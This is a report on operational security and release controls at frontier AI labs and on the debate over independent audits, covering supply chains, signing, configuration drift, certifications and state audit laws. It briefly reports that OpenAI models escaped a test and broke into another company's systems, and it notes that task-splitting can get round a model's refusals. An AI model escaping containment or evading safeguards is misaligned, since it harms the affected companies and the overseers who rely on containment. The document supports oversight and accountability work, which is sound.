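# Operational security at frontier AI labs: incident reporting, release controls and the case for independent audits

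## What a lab releases and how a release is made

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are the best-known examples. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) limits the term "frontier" to general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. These companies do research, but they also publish software, including models, websites, applications and libraries, some of it every week. Nearly every release depends on code and services from outside the company.

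Operational security is the everyday practices that stop people from exposing, stealing or altering a company's systems, code, keys and data. (A key is a secret string of characters that unlocks an account or signs a file.) An incident is an event in which a company's systems or models cause harm, or expose or reach something they should not. Most of this is the same at a frontier lab as at any software company. A lab is less typical in that its most valuable asset is a file that a thief could copy, and the behaviour of its main product depends on settings that the company can change at any hour.

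### What a lab ships

That file holds the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. Some labs publish their weights, after which anyone can download, run and modify the model, and the lab cannot recall it. The strongest models of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are closed-weight, which means that the file normally stays on servers run by the lab or a business partner, and customers only send requests to the model. Labs do sometimes transfer custom weights to a data centre under a customer's control, as Brundage and colleagues point out.

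Customers of a closed model buy a hosted service, which they reach through a website, an app or an application programming interface (API). An API lets another company's program send text to the model and get an answer. The lab runs much more than the model's weights to provide this service. For example, it puts a system prompt, a block of standing instructions, ahead of each conversation to shape how the model responds. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, the reference page for a June 2026 model, links to the model's system prompt for the company's website and apps.

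Screening software can matter as much as the prompt. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the two models have the same price and input and output limits, but only Fable 5 comes with safety classifiers, which can decline certain requests. When Fable 5 declines a request, the API returns a successful response with a special label, so a customer's program that checks only for errors may treat the refusal as an ordinary answer.

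Labs also ship programs that people install, such as desktop applications and command-line tools, which programmers operate by typing into a text window. Command-line tools carry more risk because they act on the user's computer. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, runs operating-system commands, and when it runs directly on Windows it has no sandbox to limit what those commands can access. Someone who tampers with such a tool can in principle do anything its user can do.

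Code packages are libraries that developers build into their own products. For instance, Google publishes the core of its command-line tool, Gemini CLI, as a separate package. Developers download packages from a package registry, a public store such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python.

A lab also runs many systems that it never releases. Brundage and colleagues list research models, preview builds for partners, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. They warn that an examiner can find no problems with the flagship product and miss a riskier system elsewhere in the company.

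### From source code to the user's machine

A product's software supply chain is all the outside code, tools and services used to build and deliver it. The release pipeline is the series of steps that turns source code, or a trained model, into something users receive. Google's *Gemini CLI releases* describes one tool's pipeline in enough detail to follow it from start to finish.

A release starts with the source code that engineers write. Gemini CLI's engineers commit their changes to a shared main copy on GitHub, a code-hosting service. Someone with legitimate access might slip in a harmful change, or an intruder might break into the system that stores the code. SLSA's *Supply chain threats*, a catalogue that accompanies a public standard for tamper-resistant builds, recommends two-person review to guard against the insider and better-protected storage to guard against the intruder. Neither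 measure does much about an honest mistake that both reviewers miss.

Almost every program relies on code from outside. Each outside piece that a program needs to build or run is called a dependency. Gemini CLI depends on many JavaScript libraries written by other people, and some of these rely on further libraries. Each dependency has its own authors, build machines and passwords, so, as SLSA stresses, each is exposed to the same list of threats as the program itself. A lab that reviews every line of its own code can still ship a dependency that someone else has sabotaged. The author of a library can also withdraw it without warning, which may stop the lab's build.

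An automated build then turns the source into files that a computer can run. Google's build first runs tests and checks style and data types, then converts the engineers' TypeScript into plain JavaScript. It produces ordinary packages for npm and a single bundled file that includes nearly all the third-party libraries. The bundle's libraries are fixed on the day of the build, while npm fetches libraries on the day each user installs the tool. A library compromised between the build and the installation can therefore reach npm users, unless Google has locked every version.

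An intruder on the build machine can insert code that appears nowhere in the source, so source review will not find it. Provenance attestations, which are signed records of the source and build system that produced a file, exist largely for this case. A build can also include files by mistake, and Google tells staff who change the packaging to do a dry run, open the resulting archives and check that they contain the right files. The form for manual releases has an option to skip the tests, though Google advises against using it for production releases.

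Code signing attaches a cryptographic mark to a program, which shows who issued it and that nobody has altered it since. With each release of Claude Code, for example, Anthropic computes a checksum, a short value that changes if the file does, for every build of the program. It then signs a single list of these checksums, so a user who verifies that one signature can check any of the files against the list. Anthropic has signed this list only since version 2.1.89. Earlier releases had checksums alone, which are weaker evidence because an attacker who can replace the program on a server can often replace the checksum beside it.

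The Mac and Windows versions also carry the kind of signature each system uses. Linux has no equivalent central authority, and OpenAI signs the Linux version of its Codex tool through Sigstore, a public service that lets the company sign without creating its own private key. All these signatures prove where a file came from, but they don't prove that it is safe. If harmful code got in at an earlier step, the lab will sign that code too, and a thief who has the signing key can sign any file.

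Next, the lab publishes the release to the registry. Google sends Gemini CLI to npm through an in-house gateway that manages all packages under the company's name. According to Google's *Gemini CLI installation, execution, and releases*, new code goes out every night on a "nightly" channel, moves to "preview" within a week, and after a further week becomes "stable", the version that the ordinary install command fetches. An on-call engineer triggers the promotion each Tuesday. Someone with stolen publishing credentials could bypass this process and upload a malicious version directly. Google's promotion workflow would catch a crude attempt, but only at the next promotion, when it halts if a current version on npm lacks a matching tag in the source repository or a matching release on GitHub. The workflow doesn't check that the files' contents match. Attackers can also publish a separate package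 under a very similar name.

Google prefers to fix a bad release by pointing the channel's label back at an older version. New users then get the older version, but people who have already installed the bad one keep it until they or an updater replace it.

Installing a package carries risk because the package can run its own code on the user's machine during installation. The npm version of Claude Code does this for a harmless reason, to put in place the program it has downloaded for the user's system. After that, updates matter more than the first install. Claude Code's standard installation checks for new versions at startup and periodically while it runs, downloads them in the background, and switches to them at the next start. By default, users get every release immediately, so a bad release spreads as quickly as a repair. Users can instead choose a "stable" channel, which typically runs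 about a week behind and skips releases with major faults, and a company can block updates entirely.

### How a hosted model changes

Users do not have to do anything when a lab releases a hosted model. The lab can replace the weights, the serving software, or the prompts and filters around the model while users keep sending requests to the same address.

Labs give customers some control over which weights they use. Anthropic's 2025 page *The next generation of Claude Models* distinguished dated snapshots, which stay fixed, from aliases, which are short names that Anthropic moved to the newest snapshot, typically within a week of its release. A developer who used an alias could get a different model without changing any code. Snapshots are not kept forever. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, promised to keep it until at least June 9, 2027, and released its successor on September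 1, 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*.

A model's behaviour can change even when its weights do not. Brundage and colleagues use the term "configuration drift" for changes to the system around an unchanged model: system prompts, input and output filters, available tools, memory, monitoring thresholds, and the rules that route requests between models. A lab can relax a filter or change the routing for only some users, or only at certain times of day. Brundage and colleagues also report that outside testers have seen providers switch to weaker or compressed models under heavy load without telling anyone, and that testers have few ways to confirm when this happens.

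Someone who installs Claude Code has a file and can compare its checksum with other users'. A user of a hosted model sees only its answers, which vary between requests even when the model hasn't changed. Some researchers try to identify models by statistical patterns in their output, which can reveal that something changed. Finding out what changed, who approved it and which tests they ran requires the company's own records. Hosting does have a safety advantage, because the lab can undo a bad change for everyone at once.

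### Four checks that people call audits

Labs first check their releases internally. Google's *Release confidence strategy* describes how the Gemini CLI team decides whether a preview may become stable. The automated tests must pass, although a failure in one set of Windows tests should be investigated but does not block the release. Maintainers must have used the preview for a week. A release manager works through a checklist by hand, logging in by each method, asking for a joke and having the tool create a file. Staff then look for a rise in errors and check that scores on the regular model tests are within their usual range. Because this review is internal, the people who decide work for the company that wants to ship. The review is well suited to finding malfunctions, but a tampered library that left every feature working could pass all of these checks.

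Certification checks whether a company meets a general security standard, such as ISO 27001. A SOC 2 report serves a similar purpose, though it is not strictly a certificate. arc42's *SOC 2* explains that a licensed accountant examines a company's controls over security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, and writes a report that the company shares with customers. The AICPA, the American accountants' body that sets the rules, states in *System and Organization Controls* that the purpose is to help users judge the risks of outsourcing services. The same criteria can be applied to a payroll processor and an AI lab, which helps a bank compare suppliers, but they were not written with stolen model weights or a quietly altered safety filter in mind. Brundage and colleagues regard conventional security auditing as mature and widespread, and outside assessment of AI-specific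 risks as far less developed.

A model evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, for example whether it can help with a cyberattack or will deceive its users. Outside groups run many of these, usually with no more access than an ordinary customer has. The results describe the model in the configuration that the testers received. They say almost nothing about who can publish to the lab's npm account. (Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" more broadly, for any measurement of a system or of the organisation that runs it.)

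In an independent audit, an outside party with access to non-public information checks a company's claims and practices. The auditor of a release pipeline might read the build logs, interview the release manager, and establish whether the two-person review that the company advertises took place. A SOC 2 examiner is also an outsider who sees private records, but the two examine different things. The audits that Brundage and colleagues propose would cover the lab's statements about safety and security, its models, its computing hardware and how it makes decisions, and the results would lapse when the systems changed too much. In January 2026 they wrote that auditing in this full sense did not yet exist, though they counted a review of one Anthropic risk report by the research group METR among the first examples at the lowest of their four levels of assurance.

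### The question in dispute

Everyone in this debate agrees that releases should be checked, but they disagree over who should do the checking and what evidence the checkers should be able to demand. The paper's lead author, Miles Brundage, once worked on policy at OpenAI and now runs AVERI, a nonprofit institute. Kahn (2026) reported its founding and its call for outside audits in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*. Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to do the checking while governments set the standards and discipline bad auditors. Others would leave the checking to the companies, which know their systems best, or give it to government inspectors, who can compel answers.

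Google's and Anthropic's public instructions describe the procedure that staff should follow, but an outsider cannot tell from them whether staff followed it on a given day. A signature or checksum lets an outsider confirm a narrow fact without trusting anyone's account. Most of the other evidence, and nearly all the evidence about a hosted model, is in logs, approval records and people's memories inside the company. Letting an outsider examine these makes the company's claims easier to test, but it also gives one more party access to material that the lab is trying to protect.

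## The case for leaving the checks to the companies

Under self-checking, a lab reviews its own releases and decides which outsiders, if any, to let in. Supporters of this approach usually accept, at most, a legal duty for the lab to tell the public how it manages risk, with no requirement that an auditor or inspector confirm the account.

The main defenders of company-run checks are trade associations that fought audit proposals in California and New York, a startup group that objected to one in Illinois, and some policy analysts who prefer light regulation. Some of them oppose any compulsory audit of a private company's AI, while others mainly object to state governments writing the rules.

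California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, is close to what many of them accept. It requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, according to *SB 813* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a later bill. An earlier version of SB 53 would also have required them to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. Legislators dropped that requirement, along with similar ones in bills on companion chatbots and AI in health care. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that tech industry lobbying had weakened SB 53 before it passed.

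### Inside knowledge and speed

The engineers who built a system know where it tends to break and have the access to fix it. An auditor has to learn the system first. Illinois's 2026 law, SB 315, calls for an audit once a year. Google promotes a new version of Gemini CLI to its stable channel about once a week, so about fifty releases would go out between annual audits.

Some checks also have to run all the time. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) says OpenAI monitors everything its Astra model does, including its written reasoning, and requires an alignment evaluation before more staff can use the model. Lehane is OpenAI's head of global affairs and also supports outside audits. A visiting auditor could hardly run these checks in OpenAI's place, though it could ask whether OpenAI had run them.

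The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, told California legislators in a 2025 letter that they should consider "more widely used and workable accountability tools, like impact assessments". In an impact assessment, the company studies and documents the likely effects of its own system. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), which quotes the letter, shows that the Alliance saw a use for rules on audits of government AI systems, which state law already required. The Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed adding compulsory audits to New York's frontier safety bill, the RAISE Act. It pointed out that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models lets providers choose internal assessments over external ones, and argued that an audit duty would bring "inflexible compliance costs without increasing safety".

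The most direct reply is that engineers who know about a fault can still be under pressure to ship. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) suggests that outside assessments could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in expertise that the company lacks. The Senate committee's staff added that a lab that spends longer on safety may lose ground to one that doesn't, and that requiring all labs to be audited would remove some of that advantage. Speed is a good reason to keep internal review, which nobody in this debate proposes to abolish. It is a weaker reason to forbid outside audits, since engineers can repair a fault today and explain it to an auditor in six months.

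### Rules that go out of date

In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a study of the California, New York and Illinois laws, John Bailey calls mandated transparency "the right starting point", arguing that AI develops too quickly for detailed rules to keep up. A particular test or filter written into law may be out of date within a year because labs have changed how they build models. A duty to publish avoids this problem because each company writes its own commitments and can revise them, while the law holds the company to whatever it has promised.

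Gavin Newsom, California's governor, gave a related reason for vetoing a broader frontier AI bill in 2024, writing that methods for dealing with catastrophic risk were still changing quickly. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, finds signs that a consensus has since formed on having developers write and publish safety frameworks, even as the federal government has opposed state regulation.

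An audit doesn't have to rest on detailed rules, however. The auditor in the early version of SB 53 would have checked whether a developer followed its own safety protocol. If the developer rewrote the protocol, the auditor would have used the new one. This addresses the worry about outdated rules, but a company with a vague protocol would pass easily. Bailey's position also has a weakness, because although anyone can read a published commitment, most of the evidence that staff kept it is inside the company.

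Another way to keep standards current is to give the job to a standing body. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised this feature of SB 813, a California bill on outside assessors of AI. In the draft before the Assembly committee in July 2026, a seven-member commission set the standards. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that "no seven individuals can reasonably be expected to possess the collective expertise" to judge AI in medicine, finance, transport and every other field. It pointed to established standards organisations, which convene thousands of experts over many years, and would have dropped its opposition if the bill had been amended. But a process that takes many years is also likely to trail the technology, which was Bailey's concern. The law that Newsom signed puts the framework under an existing department, the Government Operations Agency, according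 to Senator McNerney's office.

Several opponents care more about which government writes the rules. TechNet, another trade association, warned that Ohio and Connecticut were working on their own versions of SB 813, and that a developer could face several conflicting sets of "best practices". Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls such a patchwork "costly, confusing, and self-defeating" in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI*, but accepts that a federal framework could benefit consumers and industry, provided it overrides state rules. Lehane answers that states should converge on similar safeguards, which Congress could later adopt for the whole country. The patchwork objection has little force against a single national audit duty.

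### A profession that barely exists

Auditing a lab takes people who understand both AI and auditing, and the trade associations doubt there are enough of them. In 2025 the Business Software Alliance described the field as immature and said it lacked comprehensive standards for conducting an audit, a framework to govern auditors' conduct, and enough resources to do the work. A joint letter from the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, TechCA and CCIA called the field "virtually non-existent". The Center for American Entrepreneurship makes the same objection to the Illinois audit duty in *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* (2026), writing that "no infrastructure currently exists, in Illinois or anywhere else" to conduct such audits credibly.

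The best-supported objection to independent audits is probably that good evaluations are hard to build. The Center for Democracy and Technology, which sees value in outside assessment, concedes that it is still notoriously hard to make them measure what assessors intend. A weak audit could also do some harm if it reassured customers and officials who would otherwise have asked questions.

The joint letter's signatories wanted auditors to be certified professionals who work to clear standards, keep company information confidential, and face legal consequences for negligence or misconduct. The Assembly committee's staff took this as evidence that the lack of rules for auditors was a bigger obstacle than a lack of interest in audits.

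Yet the associations sent the letter to oppose AB 1405, a bill to create a public register of AI auditors and set rules for their conduct. A coalition that included TechNet also made the narrower argument that the bill's protections for whistleblowers at audit firms duplicated existing law and might confuse employees about where to report. By September 2026, the Business Software Alliance was objecting that California was building its own regime while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

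Supporters of audits reply that the profession won't grow until someone creates the demand and the rules. Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, argued that people move to fill new markets and that the state can help them do so. Both sides can claim some support from the timetable, because California has given itself until January 1, 2029 to set up the register.

### What business customers already ask for

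A bank that sends customer records to an AI service usually wants proof that the supplier protects them. It may ask for a SOC 2 report or an ISO certificate, and a lab that can't produce one risks losing the sale. Businesses can also pay for independent tests of an AI product, as CIO Dive notes, without being legally required to. On this argument, market pressure already subjects labs to outside examination without a new regulator.

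A Type 1 SOC 2 report covers the design of a company's controls (its procedures for preventing or catching problems) on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six months or a year. Both types always cover security, and the company can add other areas, such as privacy. The examiner normally looks at how the company approves changes to its software, for instance by picking a sample of changes and asking for the test results and approvals, so a SOC 2 report can cover part of the release pipeline.

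ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A company that follows it lists its information assets and the risks to them, chooses controls, makes someone responsible for each, and corrects what fails. An outside certification body checks that this system exists and that staff use it. ISO 42001, published in December 2023, applies the same approach to AI. Its certifiers check that the company has policies, assigns responsibilities, and assesses how its AI systems might affect people, but they don't run the model to see whether the assessments are right.

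By the end of 2025, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all had SOC 2 Type 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates for their main business services. Anthropic announced an ISO 42001 certificate in January 2025, and Google Cloud also had one by the end of that year. ISO certificates normally last three years, with a shorter audit each year, so these should still be in force unless a certifier has withdrawn one.

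| Standard | What the outsider examines | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 2 | Whether chosen controls worked over a set period | Whether a particular release was safe |
| ISO 27001 | Whether the company manages risks to its information | Whether a determined thief could still take the weights |
| ISO 42001 | Whether the company has and uses a process for managing AI risks | Whether a given model is dangerous or its filters work |

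The company also decides what each examination covers, so it can include the paid business service and leave out a research cluster or an internal test system. An examiner who finds every approval in order has learned little about whether a recent change to a safety filter made the model more likely to help with a cyberattack.

The argument is also weaker for risks to the public than for ordinary data security, because customers mainly press for what affects them. A bank has good reason to demand that an AI company protect its records and keep the service running. It has much less reason to pay for a study of how a model might harm strangers, who have no contract with the company that they could cancel in protest.

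### Secrets and small firms

Every outsider with access to a lab's systems is another person an attacker can bribe, trick or rob. The joint letter to California legislators proposed a duty for auditors to protect trade secrets and other business information. Lehane favors federal audits over state ones on similar grounds, saying that Congress could set one standard for assessors' security and for their access to highly sensitive material.

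Confidentiality rules partly address this concern. Under the 2025 version of AB 1405, an auditor could disclose a client's confidential information only with written permission or in listed cases, such as a subpoena or a regulator's inquiry. Anthropic's 2026 proposal for federal law would bar evaluators from copying, keeping or disclosing secrets, while leaving them mostly free to publish criticism. Such rules limit what an honest auditor does with the secrets, but they don't prevent someone from stealing them by hacking the auditor's network.

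Labs sometimes give outsiders access voluntarily. Anthropic, for example, says it is giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR. In such an arrangement the company picks the evaluator and can set the limits, whereas the audit clause dropped from SB 53 would have entitled the auditor to any material reasonably necessary for the job. Opponents of compulsory access can fairly say that it is harder to contain, though supporters can answer that an evaluator who depends on an invitation may be slower to criticise.

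Two large companies, IBM and Meta, said that New York's bill would place unworkable burdens on small developers, PYMNTS reported. Alex Bores, the assemblyman behind the bill, replied that it would cover only companies spending at least $100 million to train frontier models. Illinois's audit requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A startup that builds on someone else's model would fall well below both thresholds. The complaint is stronger for developers just above the threshold. A fixed audit fee would take a larger share of their revenue than of Google's, and if good auditors are scarce, the largest labs may hire them first.

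### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

Some labs have endorsed legislation on AI auditors, so the case against compulsory audits is not simply the labs' view. Governor Newsom signed California's two auditor bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, on September 9, 2026 (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*). OpenAI endorsed both that day. Anthropic had already done so, according to Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California*, which cites Politico.

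Supporting these bills committed both companies to fairly little, since SB 813 sets up a voluntary framework and AB 1405 regulates auditors. Both also backed the Illinois bill, and this is stronger evidence because that bill makes large developers pay for an audit every year.

Both companies have changed their positions. In 2024 Anthropic expected outside testing to become a legal requirement eventually, but thought it too early to know which standards would work. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted mandatory tests and audits, and a power to block the release of models that fail. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI had opposed the bill, and asked California to strengthen it only after its own models escaped a test and broke into another company's systems. Lehane acknowledges that OpenAI declined to endorse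 some of the bills it now supports, and says it changed its mind because of a recent jump in capabilities.

OpenAI still wants companies to do much of the work. It is developing its own framework for reporting serious cases in which a model acts against its developers' intentions, and wants to agree on monitoring standards with other labs without waiting for Congress. But Lehane writes that these standards should complement mandatory federal rules because, at present, "frontier laboratories largely set their own rules for managing frontier risks", an argument the trade associations would be unlikely to make.

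## The case for independent auditors

The trade associations doubt that anyone is ready to audit a frontier lab. Brundage and colleagues agree with much of that, and their paper is largely a plan for creating a profession of frontier AI auditors.

Their first reason for wanting outside auditors is that pressure to ship can lead a lab's safety staff to narrow a review or sign off on it early. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a case where regulators deferred too much to a manufacturer's own certification and commercial pressure outweighed safety.

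Advocates of independent audits don't think publishing more information would be enough, because many of the relevant details are legitimately secret and need an expert to interpret them. An auditor can read those details and publish only a conclusion. An auditor who works with several labs can also notice when one of them lacks a safeguard that the others use. Buyers would benefit too, since a careless lab can now make the same safety claims as a careful one while spending less.

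Some of the people making this case have an interest in it. The paper's contributors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, which already test AI models and would be obvious candidates for the work. (Contributors did not have to endorse every claim.)

### What an audit would cover

Under the paper's definition, an auditor uses "deep, secure access to non-public information" to verify what a company claims about safety and security, and to evaluate its systems and practices against outside standards as well as its own policies. The evaluation is meant to deal with labs whose own policies are vague, but the outside standards lack detail. Brundage and colleagues concede that existing laws mostly require a company to have a safety policy but specify little about its contents, so an auditor would have to rely on industry practice and expert judgement.

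The audits would cover four kinds of risk:

- **Intentional misuse**, such as criminals using a model for cyberattacks or fraud.
- **Unintended behaviour**, such as a system permanently deleting important files.
- **Information security**, which includes theft of weights or customer data and sabotage of AI systems.
- **Emergent social phenomena**, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

Most weaknesses in a release pipeline fall under information security, though a carelessly relaxed safety filter would fall under misuse or unintended behaviour. Information security is also the least contested of the four categories. According to the paper, it is the only one that company policies, the California and New York frontier laws, and the European Union's code of practice all cover in full.

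The audits examine the whole company. Brundage and colleagues worry about what they call abstraction errors, in which an auditor is right about one part of a company but wrong about its overall risk. This can happen when the auditor doesn't examine an internal model, or when the company changes settings after the audit or combines parts that are safe separately. For example, a model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still help with it when a program splits the job into many small steps.

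A lab may guard its public API well but leave its training servers or code repositories exposed. Someone who steals the model's weights that way can run the model without the lab's filters. According to the paper, at least two frontier companies have already had AI research stolen.

Auditors would look at computing hardware and governance as well as models and software. If a lab can't account for how it uses its chips, it may be running a model the auditor doesn't know about. Governance includes who can override a release check and whether staff feel free to object. An audit could still focus on one area, such as the release pipeline, if the auditor explained how the findings related to the rest of the company.

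### Four levels of assurance

An AI Assurance Level (AAL) describes how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion, not how safe the lab is. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a lab's safeguards are very poor.

At AAL-1, a small team spends between a few weeks and a few months on one AI system. It sends requests to several versions of the model, reads the model's written reasoning, and turns safety filters on and off. The company also supplies an organisation chart, an overview of its safeguards and a few internal documents. The team takes most other information on trust from formal statements by the company's staff. It might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. It could easily miss an ability that takes skill to bring out, or fail to notice that nobody follows a written procedure. Brundage and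 colleagues acknowledge that some professions wouldn't call this an audit at all.

An AAL-2 audit takes months, and the auditor relies mainly on evidence gathered first-hand. The company provides access to some of the model's internals, samples of its training and testing logs, records of computing use, information on past incidents, and its unredacted safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. The auditor interviews staff in several departments, repeats some of the company's tests, and checks that the model under examination is the one customers use. The auditor may conclude, for example, that the company followed its release procedure for a particular deployment. An audit at this level can expose negligence and cherry-picked test results, but it still assumes that the samples are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone.

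At AAL-3, auditors work with a lab for several years, with full access to every model and the right to examine any system or decision. They could state, for instance, that the lab has carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size. They have to trust that their monitoring tools work and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. They could still miss very sophisticated deception, compromised hardware, or weaknesses that the whole industry shares, such as unknown problems in open-source code. These shared weaknesses matter a good deal for release pipelines.

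AAL-4 is for readers who suspect that a well-funded company is trying hard to cheat. Several independent teams would make unannounced inspections, check tamper-evident logs, and take sample chips apart to look for interference. They could confirm that a company had kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts at evasion. The idea comes partly from arms control, and the paper suggests that such audits might one day verify an AI agreement between the United States and China. The teams would still have to trust well-studied cryptography, and they could miss a method of evasion that nobody had thought of.

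In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-1 was achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year, given some investment. They called AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought heavy investment might make AAL-3 possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year. Much of the difficulty lies in knowing that the company has shown the auditor everything. An employee can switch off a safety feature or carry weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, and either act may leave little trace. For now, the paper recommends AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

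Its cost estimates, which it describes as very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels. For a developer at the Illinois threshold of $500 million in revenue, a $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of revenue. Staff time would add to this, but the fee alone seems unlikely to drive such a company out of business.

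### The scale applied to a release pipeline

The following example applies Brundage and colleagues' scale to an imaginary lab, because they don't work out what their levels would mean for a release pipeline. The lab publishes a command-line tool on npm every week and also serves a hosted model. Its written policy requires two people to review each change and a full set of tests to pass before each release.

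An AAL-1 auditor would ask for the policy, an outline of the build system, a list of the people who can publish to npm, and a formal statement that staff follow the policy. The auditor could compare these documents with one another and with public evidence. For example, if the policy promises a provenance attestation with every release, the auditor can check npm for attestations for the last ten releases. For the hosted model, the auditor could send the same harmful requests with the filters on and off, which would at least show whether the filters have any effect.

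The auditor could then report, for example, that in three weeks it found no glaring conflict between the tool's release policy and the documents and packages it examined. That wouldn't establish that two people had reviewed last Tuesday's release, because the auditor would have only the company's word for it. The report also wouldn't cover the desktop application or any internal tool that another team builds in its own way.

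At AAL-2, the auditor would choose which releases to examine, preferably from npm's public list of versions, so that the lab couldn't leave out an awkward one. For each release, the auditor would ask for the review record, the test results, the build log and the name of the person who approved it. Some further checks would be possible:

- Rebuild a few releases from source and compare the results with the published files.
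- Take the list of publishing accounts from the system itself and look for people who have left the company.
- Ask on-call engineers, in private, how often they skip the tests when they are in a hurry.
- Read the reports on past incidents and find out whether the promised repairs took place.

For the hosted model, the auditor would instead want the change records for its system prompt, filters and routing, including who approved each change. Statistical signatures, which the paper lists as an AAL-2 method, could help confirm that the audited model is the one answering customers. They are less useful for checking the settings around the model because, as Brundage and colleagues note, researchers have hardly studied whether an outsider can reliably detect a changed prompt or filter.

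This auditor could report much more, for example that 38 of 40 sampled releases had the required reviews and tests, and that two emergency releases skipped the tests without permission. The lab could then fix the problem, and a customer could ask whether it had. The finding would still depend on the sample being representative and the records being genuine.

A lab may already pay specialists to try to break into its systems. Brundage and colleagues would let that work continue under separate contracts, as long as the lead auditor could see the results and look for gaps. For example, a specialist in office networks might not check who can change a model's safety filter.

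### Who pays, who checks and how long a finding lasts

Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, which had auditors but still collapsed in accounting scandals, as a warning about audit firms that earn most of their money from a few large clients. They want auditors to disclose their financial ties, avoid depending on any one client, and keep audits strictly separate from consulting. Other professions often consider a firm too dependent on a client that provides 10% or 15% of its annual fees. A specialist AI auditor might struggle to stay below that limit because there are so few frontier labs, and they suggest that the limit may have to be higher. This is a weakness in the plan, because an auditor with four possible clients can hardly afford to lose one.

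An auditor's fee should not depend on the result, but even an auditor paid a flat fee may hope that a favorable report will bring more work. Brundage and colleagues therefore prefer that auditors not depend directly on the audited company for money. They called for urgent research into other ways to fund audits, with progress by the end of 2026. At AAL-3, they would require the money to come from a source other than the audited company. Standard contract terms would also make it harder for a lab to shop around for the least demanding auditor.

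People who move between labs and audit firms, in either direction, would have to wait out a cooling-off period. But many of the people who understand frontier models have recently worked for a lab or own shares in one, and shares in a private company can be hard to sell. As a compromise, the paper proposes barring lead auditors from holding direct shares in the company they audit, while letting other team members hold shares if they disclose them. A recent employee could do a narrow technical job under a lead auditor, who would be responsible for the whole audit.

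Auditors would list the conditions each finding depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and the finding would lapse or drop to a lower status when those conditions changed. Areas that change slowly, such as governance, might need a deep review once or twice a year. A major release or serious incident would prompt another review, and automated monitoring would track settings that change daily. Nobody has yet agreed how large a change should cancel a finding. The command-line tool has weekly releases, so if every release counted, an audit of it would be out of date before the auditor finished writing the report.

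If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would assume the worst about whatever the company withheld. The company could correct factual errors in the draft report and record its objections. Its board would receive the full report, and the public would get a summary that the auditor had confirmed was fair.

Finally, an oversight board would supervise the auditors. It would be modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after Enron to supervise the accountants of listed companies. The AI board would be a nonprofit that could pay more than government salaries, and its standards would need government approval. It would accredit auditors, inspect their work (sometimes by having a second team repeat an audit), and fine them or withdraw their credentials. Many of its members would come from outside both AI and auditing, to make it harder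 for either industry to capture the board.

### What state law requires

States have adopted parts of this plan, but only Illinois has required frontier labs to undergo regular audits. A California bill from December 2026, AB 1 (the ASSURE Act), would go further.

| Measure | Audit compulsory for developers? | Who picks the auditor | Timing | Software supply chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | No | The developer, if it wants an audit | In force January 1, 2027; state criteria due by January 1, 2028 | No mention |
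| California AB 1405 | No, but auditors must register | The developer, from the register | Registration duty starts January 1, 2029 | No mention |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year, for large developers | Presumably the developer | Signed July 2026 | Only through a general cybersecurity duty |
| New York RAISE Act | No | No auditor required | No audit duty to start | Only through general information security |
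| California AB 1 (bill) | Yes, through embedded evaluators at large developers | The state | Introduced December 7, 2026; not yet law | No mention in the official summary |

SB 813, one of the two California laws covered in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, is voluntary for developers, though the headline could suggest otherwise. It requires the Government Operations Agency to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state recognises as expert in assessing AI risks. These auditors may charge the companies they assess market-rate fees, but the fee can't depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending auditors, and must consider lapses in the auditors' own cybersecurity as a possible ground.

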